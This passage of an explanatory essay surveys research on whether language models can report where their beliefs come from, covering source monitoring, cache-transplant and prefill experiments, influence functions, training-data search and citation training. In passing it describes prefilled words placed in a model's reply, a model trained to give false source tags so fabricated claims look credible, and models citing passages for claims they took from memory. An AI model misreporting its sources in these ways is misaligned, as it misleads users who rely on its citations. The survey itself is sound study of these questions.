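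Admittedly, identical weights are a special case. Training on texts with different wording almost always leaves at least a small difference in the weights, and the argument doesn't show that a model could never use that difference. In principle, someone with unlimited computing power could repeat the training with every possible set of texts and see which sets produced these weights. A model can't do this while answering a question, so a slight difference among billions of weights is of little use to it.

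For introspection to reveal where a belief came from, the weights must encode the origin, and the model must be able to use that information when it reports. Neither condition guarantees the other. Early in OLMo's training, a probe could find the altered sentence almost every time while the model's own answers were still guesses. Likewise, a trace of a belief's source in a model's activations wouldn't show that the model could report the source.

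Training can sometimes satisfy both conditions. Khalifa and colleagues, for example, trained a model to cite the identifiers in its training documents. But ordinary web text rarely includes such identifiers.

The argument also applies to people. Two people with identical brains would give the same account of their past, even if one of them, like Frise's Vic, had only just come into existence. People can often say where they learned something because the experience left a trace that they still have. If Sally still remembered reading about broccoli in the New York Times, she could tell by introspection that she seems to remember it. She couldn't tell whether reading the paper had produced that memory or whether, like Kent with his accident, she had only heard about it later from a friend, so someone could be perfectly accurate about her present state of mind and still be wrong about her sources.

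The rival definitions also differ on whether knowledge of a source could count as introspective. Binder and colleagues count a fact as introspective only if a stronger model with access to the first model's training data would fail to report it. On that definition, a model can never introspect that the Britannica article was among its training texts, because anyone with the data could look it up. Song and colleagues, who defend their definition with the thermometer example, compare the model with an outsider who has no special knowledge of the situation. On their definition, a model that could recover a source from its own weights with little computation might be introspecting.

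## Whether a model can tell what it just read from what it remembers

A model's belief can come from the current conversation instead of from training. Suppose a user pastes in a guidebook page that says the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889, then asks for the year, and the chatbot answers "1889". It could have taken the date from the page or from its weights, and the difference matters to the user, who can check the page but not the weights. Because the page is still in the model's context, the conversation may contain evidence of the source that a fact from training lacks.

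### How people work out where a memory came from

Psychologists call judging where remembered information came from *source monitoring*. *Investigating the roles of medial prefrontal and superior temporal cortex* distinguishes several kinds. A person may have to decide which of two friends told her something, or whether she said a word aloud or only imagined saying it. In *reality monitoring*, she has to decide whether she perceived something or her own mind produced it.

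Johnson, Taylor and Raye (1977), in *Fact and fantasy*, credit John Locke with observing that the contents of the mind come both from events in the world and from events in the mind itself. Marcia Johnson and other colleagues set out the *source monitoring framework* in 1993. According to the framework, memories carry no labels of their origin, so people infer it from a memory's features. Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Monitoring what is real*, give the example of someone who remembers hearing a news story but not seeing it, and so attributes it to the radio rather than television. Memories of perceived events tend to contain more sensory detail than memories of imagined events, which tend to contain more traces of the mental work that produced them.

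These clues can mislead. After hearing a speaker say some words, people who imagine other words in that speaker's voice are more likely to claim later that they heard them than people who imagine them in their own voice. People also guess the source from content alone. *Source memory for advertisements* describes someone who decides that she must have read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the newspaper's politics. She can do this without remembering reading it, and she will often be right because newspapers tend to print what fits their politics.

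*The effect of disagreement on children's source memory performance* reports that people seem to form most of their beliefs without recording the source, and work it out later if they need it. If so, it would be normal to forget which newspaper a belief came from, as Sally did.

Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, explain why the brain has to distinguish imagination from perception. To imagine whether a couch will fit through a door, the brain needs everything it has learned from seeing objects move. A separate system for imagination would have to duplicate that knowledge, so the brain reuses its perceptual system and must then work out whether activity there reflects a real couch or an imagined one. Imagined scenes are usually less vivid and more under a person's control, but unwanted images also come to mind, and people control what they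 attend to when they look at real things. Dijkstra and colleagues conclude that no single sign is decisive, so the brain has to weigh several. A language model is in a similar position, because it uses the same network to read a guidebook, recall a date and write its answer.

### Answering from a document or from memory

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, investigated how a model decides what to say about the source of an answer. They gave models a one-sentence document and a factual question, let them answer, and then asked whether the answer came from the document ("context") or from the model's own knowledge ("knowledge"). The instructions told the models to use a relevant document even if it conflicted with what they knew. For the question "What is the capital of France?", the expected results were:

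| Document | Answer | Source report |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | context |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | context |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | knowledge |

In the second row, as with the museum hoax, the source report is correct although the answer is false.

Afendulev and colleagues compared three explanations of these reports:

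1. The model looks at the document again when someone asks about the source, and checks whether it contains the answer.
2. The model compares the answer with its parametric knowledge. "Tokyo" isn't what it knows, so it must have come from the document.
3. Answering the question left a trace in the model's internal state, and the report depends on that trace.

The table counts against the second explanation, because the same answer, "Paris", gets different reports. The first explanation fits all four rows, but to distinguish it from the third, the researchers had to change the document and the trace one at a time.

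They did this by editing the model's *key-value cache*. As a model reads, each layer of the network computes two lists of numbers for every token, a *key* and a *value*. When the model processes a later token, it compares a third list, that token's *query*, with the earlier keys. It then gathers a mixture of the earlier values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best. If q is the query, kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of token i, and d is the length of the query and key lists, then

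weight on token i = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

information gathered = Σᵢ (weight on token i) × vᵢ

A key is a bit like the label on a folder, and a value is like the folder's contents. The software stores both in the cache so the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new word.

Above the lowest layer, a token's key and value depend on the preceding text as well as the token itself. "France" in the question therefore has different keys and values after a sentence about the capital of France than after one about snow. If someone later edits the document's keys and values, those already computed for the question and answer don't change.

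The experiment used four open models with 7 to 32 billion weights and 155 candidate facts about capitals, chemical symbols, authors and similar subjects. All the documents for a given fact had the same number of tokens, so the researchers could copy entries from one run to the same positions in another. They made their changes after the model had answered and before they asked it about the source.

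The researchers first changed the document after a model had answered. In one case, a model had read that the capital of France is Tokyo and answered "Tokyo". When the researchers deleted the document's entries or replaced them with those of an irrelevant fact, the model still reported "context" as its source. When a model had answered "Paris" from memory and they inserted a document saying that the capital is Paris, it still reported "knowledge". Across all four models, these edits changed 0% of the reports. The models could quote a replacement document word for word when asked, so they had not simply overlooked the new text.

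Next, the researchers kept the document's entries and replaced those for the question and answer. They took two runs in which the model had answered "Paris", one with a supporting document and one with the sentence about snow. After they copied the question-and-answer entries from the first run into the second, the model reported "context", although the only document it could read was about snow. Copying in the other direction made the model report "knowledge" even though it had a supporting document. On all four models, the report matched the run the entries came from in 100% of eligible cases. Copying entries from a run with the same kind of document changed nothing.

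So the report depends on a state left behind by answering the question, and the first two explanations are incomplete. This nearly meets the last condition of Martin and Deutscher's theory of remembering, that a past experience must leave a state that now helps produce the memory. After a transplant, though, the model is more like Hilary with his implanted memory of breakfast, since it reports on a document it never read in that conversation.

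The researchers then used the two smaller models to look for the part of the cache that affected the reports. For each layer, they subtracted the average values in runs with an irrelevant document from the average values in runs with a supporting one, which gave a direction from "knowledge" towards "context". They found these directions using some types of fact and tested them on others. Shifting the question-and-answer values along these directions by three times the average difference reversed between 98.9% and 100% of reports, while shifts of the same size in random directions reversed at most 1.1%.

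They also repeated the transplant but kept the recipient's own component along these directions, in both keys and values. This changed 1.1% of reports on one model and none on the other. Copying only that component changed 97.9% and 100% of reports, so a small part of the cache produces nearly all of the effect.

### Evidence that was available and evidence that was used

These percentages don't measure how often models report their sources correctly. Afendulev and colleagues kept only *eligible* runs, in which the model had already given the expected answer and the expected report, so that any later change must have come from their edit. In most conditions, 92% to 100% of runs were eligible, but only 81–82% were when the smallest model was given an irrelevant document, mostly because it refused to answer. The researchers also used only one wording of the source question and offered only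 two replies.

The documents in the main experiment were single sentences built from a template. The researchers repeated the edits and transplants with Wikipedia paragraphs and got nearly the same result: 97.2% to 100% of reports followed the transplanted entries. They haven't tested how accurate source reports are when a model works with search results or long files, as chatbots now commonly do.

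A deeper difficulty is that "context" in the trace could mean either that the document contained the answer or that the model used it. When the document says that the capital of France is Paris and the model also learned this in training, the model may take the answer from the document, from its weights, or from both. It reports "context", but nobody knows whether that report is true. In the guidebook example, the chatbot could say that it got 1889 from the page when it would have given the same answer without the page.

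One of their experiments suggests that the trace is connected with which source the model uses. The researchers moved the values along the same directions while the model was reading the question and answering it. With the false document about Tokyo, this could change the answer. When they pushed against the document, 71% of one model's answers and 51% of the other's switched to what the model remembered, despite instructions to use the document. When they pushed towards the document, 85% and 73% switched to the document's answer, despite instructions to use memory. But making the document seem more relevant could have the same effect.

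Afendulev and colleagues also kept the false document fixed and changed only the instructions, so that the model answered "Tokyo" in one run and "Paris" in the other. Directions from this comparison also changed many reports, but they might reflect the difference in answers. The researchers leave open whether the trace records the evidence available to the model, the evidence it used, or both.

It is also unclear whether these reports show privileged self-access in Song and colleagues' sense. In an unedited run, anyone who reads the transcript can predict the report by checking whether the document answers the question. The transplants changed the report without changing the visible words, which shows that the model uses a different method from that reader, but not that its method is more reliable.

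### Remembering who supplied a word

In a long conversation, a model can draw on its own earlier output as well as on documents and its weights. If a chatbot guesses a date in its second reply and treats it in its tenth as something the user said, it has mistaken its own guess for testimony. Psychologists have a standard test for this mistake in people. Garrison and colleagues showed or played 45 people well-known word pairs, such as "Laurel and Hardy". For some pairs they gave only the first word, and the participants had to supply the second. Later the participants saw or heard the first word again and had to say whether they had perceived its partner, imagined it, or never met the pair.

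The participants were more accurate about pairs they had spoken aloud than about pairs they had only thought. They more often mistook imagined words for perceived ones than the reverse. One explanation is that people expect to remember the effort of producing a word, so when they don't, they assume the word came from outside.

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted this task for six open models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families. The model either received both words of a pair and had to repeat the second, or received only the first and had to supply a second word. It then had to say whether the second word was external or internal, and rate its confidence from 1 to 6.

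When asked about a word's source immediately after the word appeared, all six models correctly identified 100% of the words they had produced. This score overstates their ability, partly because the word was still in the recent text. Some models also labeled supplied words as their own. In one version of the task, the smallest model correctly identified only 47.9% of the supplied words and labeled about half as its own.

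Many of these errors began when a model failed to copy the supplied word. Sometimes it generated a different word instead, and the question about the source then no longer had a clear answer. When the models copied the word correctly, most of them nearly always identified its source.

In a second experiment, the models worked through a whole block of 10 or 20 pairs before any questions about sources, which is closer to the human task. Now they correctly identified 66.4% of supplied words but only 47.6% of their own. In half of these runs, the researchers told the model after each reply whether it had been right. The averages in the two conditions were quite different:

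| Condition | Supplied words correct | Own words correct | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% |
| Feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% |

Without feedback, the models called 76.3% of the supplied words external, but they also called 61.5% of their own words external. Much of their accuracy on supplied words therefore came from a habit of answering "external". One model called all of its own words external in 376 of 400 runs. Feedback weakened the habit but barely changed the average accuracy across the two kinds of word, so overall the models got no better at telling them apart.

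To measure this ability separately from the habit, Ranjan and colleagues used *d′*, a statistic from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(share of own words called internal) − z(share of supplied words called internal)

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A model that labels 30% of its own words and 30% of the supplied words as internal has a d′ of zero, because its answers carry no information about the source. Without feedback, most of the models scored close to zero. Llama 3.3 70B was a clear exception, scoring 2.01 in the shorter conversations and 1.62 in the longer ones. Feedback raised its score in the shorter conversations to 2.28. The smallest Gemma model fell to −0.95, so its answers were systematically wrong. It apparently distinguished the words to some extent but swapped the labels.

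The models' confidence did not indicate which answers were right. On a six-point scale, their confidence averaged only 0.001 points higher when they were correct than when they were wrong. This average is near zero because the models were 0.06 points more confident when they were right without feedback, but 0.06 points less confident when they were right with feedback. Confidence depended far more on which model was answering than on whether the answer was correct. Llama 3.3 had the best d′ with feedback in the shorter conversations, but its confidence there tended to be higher when it was wrong. A randomly chosen correct judgment had higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one only about 34% of the time, where chance is 50%.

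Ranjan and colleagues point out that people also do well above chance on such tasks but far from perfectly, and that they can be as sure when they attribute imagined words wrongly as when they do so correctly. But the comparison is odd because a person in Garrison's experiment has no record of the study phase to consult, whereas a conversation marks which turns belong to the user and which to the model. As long as the earlier turns are in its context, the model could answer every question by finding the word and seeing who wrote it first, so its failures after a delay would be failures to look something up.

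Another possible explanation is that the software dropped the earliest pairs from some conversations, so the models could only guess. The researchers left the maximum context length at the software's default setting, which some conversations may have exceeded. The six models are also well behind the best current ones, so their scores are a poor guide to what those can do. The scores do show that a model can fail to make good use of evidence about a source even when it has access to that evidence or had it moments earlier.

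### Words put in a model's mouth

The transcript can be wrong about who wrote what. Many developer tools let a user write part of the model's reply, called a *prefill*, which the model continues as if it had written it. The turn markers attribute the prefill to the model, so a model that recognises one must be relying on something other than the markers.

In an experiment by Lindsey, Claude read a sentence and had to say the first word that came to mind. Lindsey forced the reply to be a random word, such as "bread", and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually said it was an accident. It might have worked this out by rereading the sentence and judging that "bread" was an unlikely reply, or by checking the word against what it had been about to say.

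To test this, Lindsey used concept injection, adding the pattern for "bread" to Claude's activations while it read the sentence, before the forced word. Claude then became more likely to say that it had meant to say "bread", and it invented a reason for having thought of the word. Injecting the pattern for some other word didn't have this effect, and neither did injecting "bread" after the forced reply, while Claude was reading the question about it. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study.

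Claude's judgment therefore depended partly on its internal state before the word appeared, not only on the visible text. It is less clear whether that state was an intention. If the injection made Claude process the sentence as though it were related to bread, Claude might also have reached "bread" by working out afresh what it would have said. Lindsey found that Claude could still copy the sentence correctly, so the injection hadn't replaced the text. But he describes a range of possibilities between recomputing the reply and remembering the intention.

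G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, asked Llama 3.1 70B to "think of a food" and explain why it was interesting, and then to say whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. When the answer began with a prefilled "Haggis is", the model usually said it had been prefilled. They then replaced the key-value cache entries for the user's question with entries from a question that asked the model to describe haggis. In four of the five topics they tested this way, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" fell below 1%, and in the fifth it fell to 16%.

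The researchers could also create false alarms. When the model had chosen a food freely and they swapped in the entries from the question about haggis, it could deny having written the beginning of its answer. This happened in all eight subjects they tried, though not at every timing of the swap.

The swap worked even when G. and Lindsey made it after the answer was complete, just before the model began to assess it. The model therefore seems to make the comparison only when asked. They think it compares the answer with a topic it chose and stored while reading the question. But the swapped entries also contain information about a different request, so the model might be finding that an answer about haggis fits a request for haggis and one about pizza doesn't.

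Models also rely on more superficial clues. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that some frontier models can recognise inserted text as not their own, though they often miss it and rarely mention it unless asked. They were more likely to notice when the writing style didn't match. Some were more likely to claim a programming attempt as their own if it had succeeded, and one noticed hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added by mistake. The source monitoring framework describes much the same thing in people, who judge where something came from using whatever features are available and go wrong when those features are misleading.

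### Why training leaves no such trace

Within a conversation, a model can have a usable trace of whether an answer came from a document, because the cache keeps separate entries for each token and the entries for the question and answer reflect what the model had just read. When developers trained the chatbot on the Britannica article, the network computed keys and values for that text too. The training software discarded them after using them to calculate the gradient, leaving only the change to the weights.

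A model computes a new cache for each conversation from its weights and the text in its context. The Britannica model and the copy model have identical weights, so they would have the same cache in the same conversation, and transplanting entries from one to the other would change nothing. The cache can show that a model answered without help from a document, but not which of the two websites supplied the date.

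The report "knowledge" is also not very specific. It rules out only the document in the conversation, so the date could have come from an encyclopaedia or a hoax page, or the model could have worked it out from something else. A model that goes on to name Britannica needs further evidence. Without it, the model is like the reader who decides that she must have seen a claim in a left-wing newspaper.

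Once the conversation ends and the software deletes the cache, the model has no record that a user showed it the guidebook page. If the developers later train the model on the conversation, it may learn the date, but the date will then be in the weights along with everything else the model has read about the tower.

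## Whether a model can name the training data behind an answer

When the chatbot answers "1889" without consulting a document, the date comes from its weights, which were learned from its training texts. Thousands of those texts state the date, so "the source" is ambiguous. It could mean a text that states the date, a text whose removal from training would change the answer, or the first text stating the date that the model was trained on.

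These can all be different texts. Suppose a model correctly answers that an obscure chapel opened in 1742, and that four training texts left support for this answer in its weights. We can measure that support in invented units. With less than 4 units of support, the model would answer 1724 instead.

| Order in training | Text | States the date | Support for "1742" | Support left if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
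| 1 | Parish newsletter | Yes | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | County history | Yes | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | Travel website | Yes | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | Article on an architect who was busy in the area in 1742 | No | 3 | 3 |

The newsletter, the county history and the website all state the date, and the model was trained on the newsletter first. Removing any one of the three would leave the answer unchanged, but removing all three would leave only 3 units. Removing the article on the architect would change the answer, although that article never mentions the chapel. The Eiffel Tower's date is stated thousands of times, so removing any single text would probably make no difference, and by that test the tower's date has no individual source.

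*Corroborative attribution* means pointing to texts that support an answer, and *contributive attribution* means pointing to the training data that produced it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) introduced these names because researchers had been using "attribution" for both. A user checking a date needs corroborating texts, but a reliabilist judging whether the model's belief is justified needs to know which training data produced it. Similarly, for Goldman, whether Sally's belief is justified depends on which newspaper she read, not on which newspapers would have supported it.

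The first text a model saw about something is the easiest of the three to identify, if someone kept the right records. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, trained 12 small models on Wikipedia and linked each person, place or organisation to every training step that mentions it. Their index links "the team" to the Buffalo Bills where the context makes this clear, which a search for the name would miss. But their models forgot many facts during training, so the first text to mention something may have had little lasting effect on the model.

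### Estimating the effect of a single text

The direct way to find out what a text contributed is to train the model again without it, but this takes far too much computation to do for each text. *Influence functions*, a technique from statistics, estimate the result without retraining. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) adapted them to models with up to 52 billion weights.

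Suppose training has found the weights θ* that make the average loss over N texts as small as possible. If one text z now counts for slightly more in that average, the best weights shift a little. Anything that depends on the weights shifts too, such as the log-probability of "1889", which we can call f. The influence of z on f is the rate of this shift:

influence of z on f = −(slope of f) × (inverse of the curvature) × (slope of the loss on z)

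I(z) = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ*)

The curvature H, called the *Hessian*, is a table of how the slope of the average loss with respect to each weight changes when any weight changes. Removing z from the training data would change f by about −I(z)/N.

Suppose a model has a single weight, the slope of f is 2, the slope of the loss on an article is −3 and the curvature is 4. The influence of the article is then −2 × ¼ × (−3) = 1.5. With 1,000 training texts, removing the article would lower the log-probability of "1889" by about 0.0015.

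For 52 billion weights, the full Hessian would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Grosse and colleagues approximated it by treating the layers as independent and building each layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices. They also left out some kinds of layer. The method still requires a gradient for every candidate text, so they could search only a fraction of the training data.

Grosse and colleagues acknowledge a more basic problem with the formula. It assumes that training ended at a unique best set of weights, but developers stop earlier, and many sets would do about equally well. Previous studies had found that influence functions poorly predict the effect of removing a text from a modern network's training data. Grosse and colleagues therefore interpret their estimates more narrowly, as the effect of changing how much a text counts while the model stays close to its present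 weights and outputs. An article could get a low score even if it mattered early in training by helping to reorganise the network.

"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" reports that influence usually came from many texts rather than a handful. A text had a significant influence only if phrases related to the question came before phrases related to the answer. A page that says "1889 was the year the Eiffel Tower opened" might therefore have little influence on how a model completes "The Eiffel Tower opened in", even though it states the fact.

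Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compared the texts that state a fact with the texts that affect a model's answer. Using a model of 8 billion weights, they compressed the gradient of each text to about 65,000 numbers, which they needed to compute only once. This let them search all 160 billion tokens of the training data. In a separate test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, they measured whether a method found sentences that state the fact, and how much the probability of the right answer rose when they trained the finished model for one more step on each sentence the method had found.

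Keyword search was better at finding sentences that state the fact, while the gradient method was better at finding those that raised the probability of the answer. Some influential texts only reinforced common names or typical answers. For example, a model might favor "USA" as the location of Carleton College partly because its training data mentions so many other American colleges. The two kinds of text overlapped more as models grew and trained for longer, so the gap may be smaller in today's much larger models. However, the extra training step measures the effect of adding a text at the end of training, which is not quite the same as the effect of leaving it out.

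Influence also differs between recalling a fact and working something out. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on two models' answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. They had to use a sample because ranking all the data for one question would take about as much computation as pretraining. They then looked for the answer in the 500 most influential documents:

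| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion weights | 30% | 0% |

The factual questions for the larger model were more obscure, which probably explains its lower figure. One asked when the Beinecke Library opened.

The influential documents mostly differed from one factual question to the next, but mathematical questions of the same type tended to share them. The shared documents often showed a method, such as code for calculating the slope of a line. If a chatbot works out that the Eiffel Tower's 150th anniversary falls in 2039, the texts that helped it do the sum may never mention Paris. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the documents that matter most for reasoning may have been missing from their sample. They think this unlikely, partly because the sample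 contained documents with answers to many of the steps, and these ranked low in influence.

Even a perfect influence score would not distinguish the Britannica model from the copy model, because the article and its copy consist of the same tokens.

### Searching the training data for matching text

Searching the training data for the words of the answer takes less computation. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the open OLMo models, whose largest training set has 4.6 trillion tokens. Its index sorts every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows, so the tool can look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary. The tool finds the longest stretches of an answer that occur word for word in the data, keeps the most distinctive and shows documents that contain them. This takes about four and a half seconds for a typical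 answer.

In one example, a model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool found training documents containing those words. A user can open the documents and judge whether they are trustworthy. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matches as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. The phrase can appear in a document that denies the claim, and the model might have written the same sentence even if that document had not been in its training data.

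Word-for-word search also misses texts that state the fact differently, and a model can learn a fact separately from any particular wording. The same problem arises in computer code, where a programmer can rename every variable without changing what a program does. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that after such renaming, OLMoTrace found only short fragments shared by many files and no longer ranked the true source first for longer passages.

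More flexible search methods can make the opposite mistake and choose a document on the right subject that lacks the fact. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tested this in *DataDignity* by training nine small open models on 3,537 invented encyclopaedia articles. They also wrote decoys, which kept an article's subject and much of its wording but removed or changed the facts needed to answer their questions. The best of eleven search methods had a correct document among its first ten results 37.3% of the time, averaged over plain and disguised questions. A ranking program they trained to reject decoys reached 52.2% on articles not used to train it.

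Any version of the article that kept the facts, including a paraphrase, counted as correct, so the test is closer to corroborative attribution than its setting suggests. It shows that finding a text that contains the fact can be hard, even among a few thousand articles and their variants known to be in the model's training data. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Data Trail* that outsiders can't attempt even this for most commercial models, because the developers keep their training data secret.

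### Training a model to cite its sources

A model could name its sources without searching if training linked each fact to an identifier for its document. Khalifa and colleagues tested this with 100,000 synthetic documents. They first continued pretraining a model with 1.1 billion weights on all the documents and their identifiers. Then they trained it to answer questions about half of the documents and end each answer with the right identifier, and tested it on questions about the other half. The software let it produce only identifiers that existed.

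Each document listed facts about several invented people, and its identifier combined the first three letters of their surnames, as in "bro-goo-aus-joh". A model could have guessed part of the identifier from the name in the question. To check for this, the researchers compared the model's ten best guesses for questions about different people with the same surname. The lists hardly overlapped, averaging 0.08 on a scale where 1 means identical lists. When the researchers used random eight-digit numbers as identifiers, the model still chose the right one 39.8% of the time, compared with 47.3% for the surname-based identifiers. A blind guess would almost never succeed, so this is good evidence that the model had learned to connect particular facts with particular documents.

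The design also avoids the ambiguity of "source". Each fact appeared in just one document, apart from copies with the sentences reordered, so the document that stated it was also the first to expose the model to it and very probably the one the model depended on. Ordinary training data doesn't have this property. Repeating the identifier after every sentence also made the training text about 80% longer and made the model worse at predicting normal text.

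Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, tried the idea on real documents, using titles as identifiers. Adding titles to the text was no longer enough, even with one after every fact. They had more success with what they call *active indexing*, in which another model writes many practice questions about the documents. Some questions ask what a named document contains, and others ask for facts along with the titles of the documents that support them. This practice material was seven times as long as the original documents.

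The table shows the percentage of citations that were correct. All rows but the last are for a model with 7 billion weights.

| Training | Wikipedia | Web pages | Science papers | Invented documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice in citing only | 20.0 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Title at the end of each passage | 24.1 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Title after each fact | 20.5 | 11.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Active indexing | 30.9 | 29.3 | 32.6 | 24.4 |
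| GPT-4.1, given three examples | 23.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | not tested |

The columns don't all measure the same thing. For Wikipedia and the web pages, a citation counted as correct if the document supported the claim. The model had probably learned many of these facts in its original pretraining, long before the researchers attached titles to documents, so a correct citation may name a page that states the fact but had little to do with how the model learned it. The invented documents test provenance best, because the model could not have seen their contents earlier. On those, it was right about a quarter of the time.

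In another experiment, with only the invented documents, Huang and colleagues tested whether the model was guessing titles from the subject of the question. They ranked all 6,822 titles by similarity to the question and answer, and the right title came 208th on average. When the right title was among the hardest to guess, 40% of the model's citations were still correct, compared with 55.9% when it was among the easiest. Guessing helped, but it can't account for most of the correct citations.

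In another comparison, a model recognised documents much more easily than it cited them. After training on many repetitions of the titled documents, it named the right title 74.6% of the time when shown a whole document, but 6% of the time when given only a question and its own answer. With active indexing, the figures were 95.2% and 54.2%. A model can therefore have a document's title in its weights and not produce it when asked for a source.

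### Naming a dataset or recognising a style

To correct a fault in a model, developers may need to know only which dataset the fault came from. *DebugLM* (2026) describes training two models, each with 8 billion weights, to name the dataset behind an answer. The training examples came from five datasets: facts about invented authors, medical advice, common misconceptions, harmful requests, and multiple-choice questions on hazardous science. In half of the training material, a special marker preceded the question and a tag for the dataset followed the answer. After training, the models added a tag to their answers when the question came with the marker. The tag was correct about 96% of the time, averaged over the five datasets.

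This figure is much higher than the 47.3% for individual documents, but it is weaker evidence that a model can identify where it learned something. The five datasets differ so much in subject and format that a person who had seen a few examples of each could probably sort most answers correctly. The researchers also trained a separate classifier, with only 1 billion weights, to name the dataset from an answer's text, and it was right about 98% of the time. The tagged models did no better than this classifier, which had no access to the weights of the model that wrote the answer, so their accuracy does not show privileged self-access.

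The test questions were also not in the models' training data, so a tag can only mean that a question resembles a certain dataset or that the answer draws on related material there, not that the model learned that question from it.

One experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. The researchers rewrote questions from two of the datasets as two-option multiple choice and told the models to answer with a single letter. The tagged models still named the right dataset most of the time, while the outside methods did very badly and scored close to 0% on the misconceptions. The researchers conclude that their models had learned a real link between knowledge and source and weren't relying on style.

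The experiment shows that the models can identify the dataset without relying on the style of a full written answer. But the outside methods were given only the answer, and the letter "A" could come from any of the datasets. The tagged models were also given the question, whose topic, such as a patient's symptoms or a popular myth, could hint at the dataset. A fairer comparison would have given the classifier the question too.

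The same difficulty affects the other tests. The models named the right dataset for all 576 reworded questions about invented authors, but they could have identified it from the authors' names. In another test, each question combined material from two sources. Given ten attempts, the models named both sources more than 99% of the time, but only 20–30% of their answers to the questions were correct. This suggests that the tag depends more on recognising the subject than on recalling the fact.

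A more convincing experiment would randomly split facts of the same kind between two datasets with the same style, so that they differed only in training history. The experiments with document identifiers come closer, since the 100,000 synthetic documents all used the same sentence patterns.

Tags can also be dishonest. *DebugLM* warns that someone could deliberately train a model to give false ones so that fabricated claims look credible.

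### Why models without such training invent citations

GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, was much better at answering questions than at naming the sources. On the questions about science papers, its answers scored 93% for accuracy, but none of its citations were correct. The test was harsh because it accepted only the paper the question came from, even if another paper supported the answer. The 0% for web pages is even weaker evidence, because many of the pages had no usable title and the researchers had a language model make one up, which GPT-4.1 could not have known.

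It did better on Wikipedia, with 23%, but the smaller model reached 20% there without any training on the titled documents. A Wikipedia article's title is usually the name of its subject, so a model that answers a question about the Eiffel Tower can cite the article "Eiffel Tower" without having stored any information about its training.

Many citations from older chatbots referred to works that did not exist. Huang and colleagues quote studies from 2023 and 2024 in which 86% and up to 91.4% of references were invented. In other studies, between 24% and 46% of the references that did exist were wrong. These figures are too old to describe current models, especially those that can search the web.

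Models invent references easily because of how they learn to write. A reference has a predictable form, with plausible surnames, a year, and a title made of words from the subject. A model that has read millions of references can continue the pattern one likely token at a time, without any check that the result exists. Khalifa and colleagues used software that permits only real titles, which prevents invention but still allows a model to choose the wrong document. Fewer invented references therefore wouldn't show that models had become better at identifying their sources.

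Giving a model real documents to cite doesn't solve the problem either. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested models that were given passages and told to cite them. The researchers changed a fact in every passage that stated it, so a model that gave the original version must have taken it from memory. Four models with 3 to 14 billion weights still attached a citation to 187 of 199 such claims (94%). They cited almost as often when the answer did come from a passage, which suggests that they add citations because the format calls for them, regardless of where the claim came from.

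In these cases a reader could discover the mistake because the cited passage contradicted the answer. If the passage had agreed with what the model had learned in training, the citation would have looked correct, as the chatbot's citation of Britannica might.

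## Reasons given after the fact

When a user asks the chatbot how it knows that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889, it may give a reason instead of a source, such as that Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower for the world's fair of 1889. This is true and a good reason to accept the date. But the chatbot may have produced "1889" only because that number so often follows the tower's name, and the fair may have played no part until the user asked for a reason.

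Philosophers say that a belief is *based* on a reason if the person holds the belief for that reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, most philosophers think that a belief is justified only if it is based on a reason. Ye's *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing* compares two students, Anna and Barry, who have both done exceptionally well in their papers and exams and believe they will get an A. Anna believes it because of her results, and Barry believes it because he hopes it is true. Barry's evidence is just as good as Anna's, but her belief seems better because she uses the evidence.

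A harder case is someone who finds a sound argument for what he already believes. Keith Lehrer described a superstitious lawyer whose client is accused of eight murders and plainly committed seven of them. The lawyer believes the client is innocent of the eighth because his fortune-telling cards indicate it. He then re-examines the evidence and finds a complicated line of reasoning that proves the client didn't commit the eighth murder. He can see that the reasoning is sound, but he so badly wants the killer in all eight cases to have been caught that it could never convince him on its own, and he keeps believing only because of his faith in the cards.

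Lehrer thinks the reasoning could still give the lawyer knowledge. Goldman finds this unconvincing and says that if the lawyer holds his belief only because of the cards, the belief isn't justified, however good the argument in his files.

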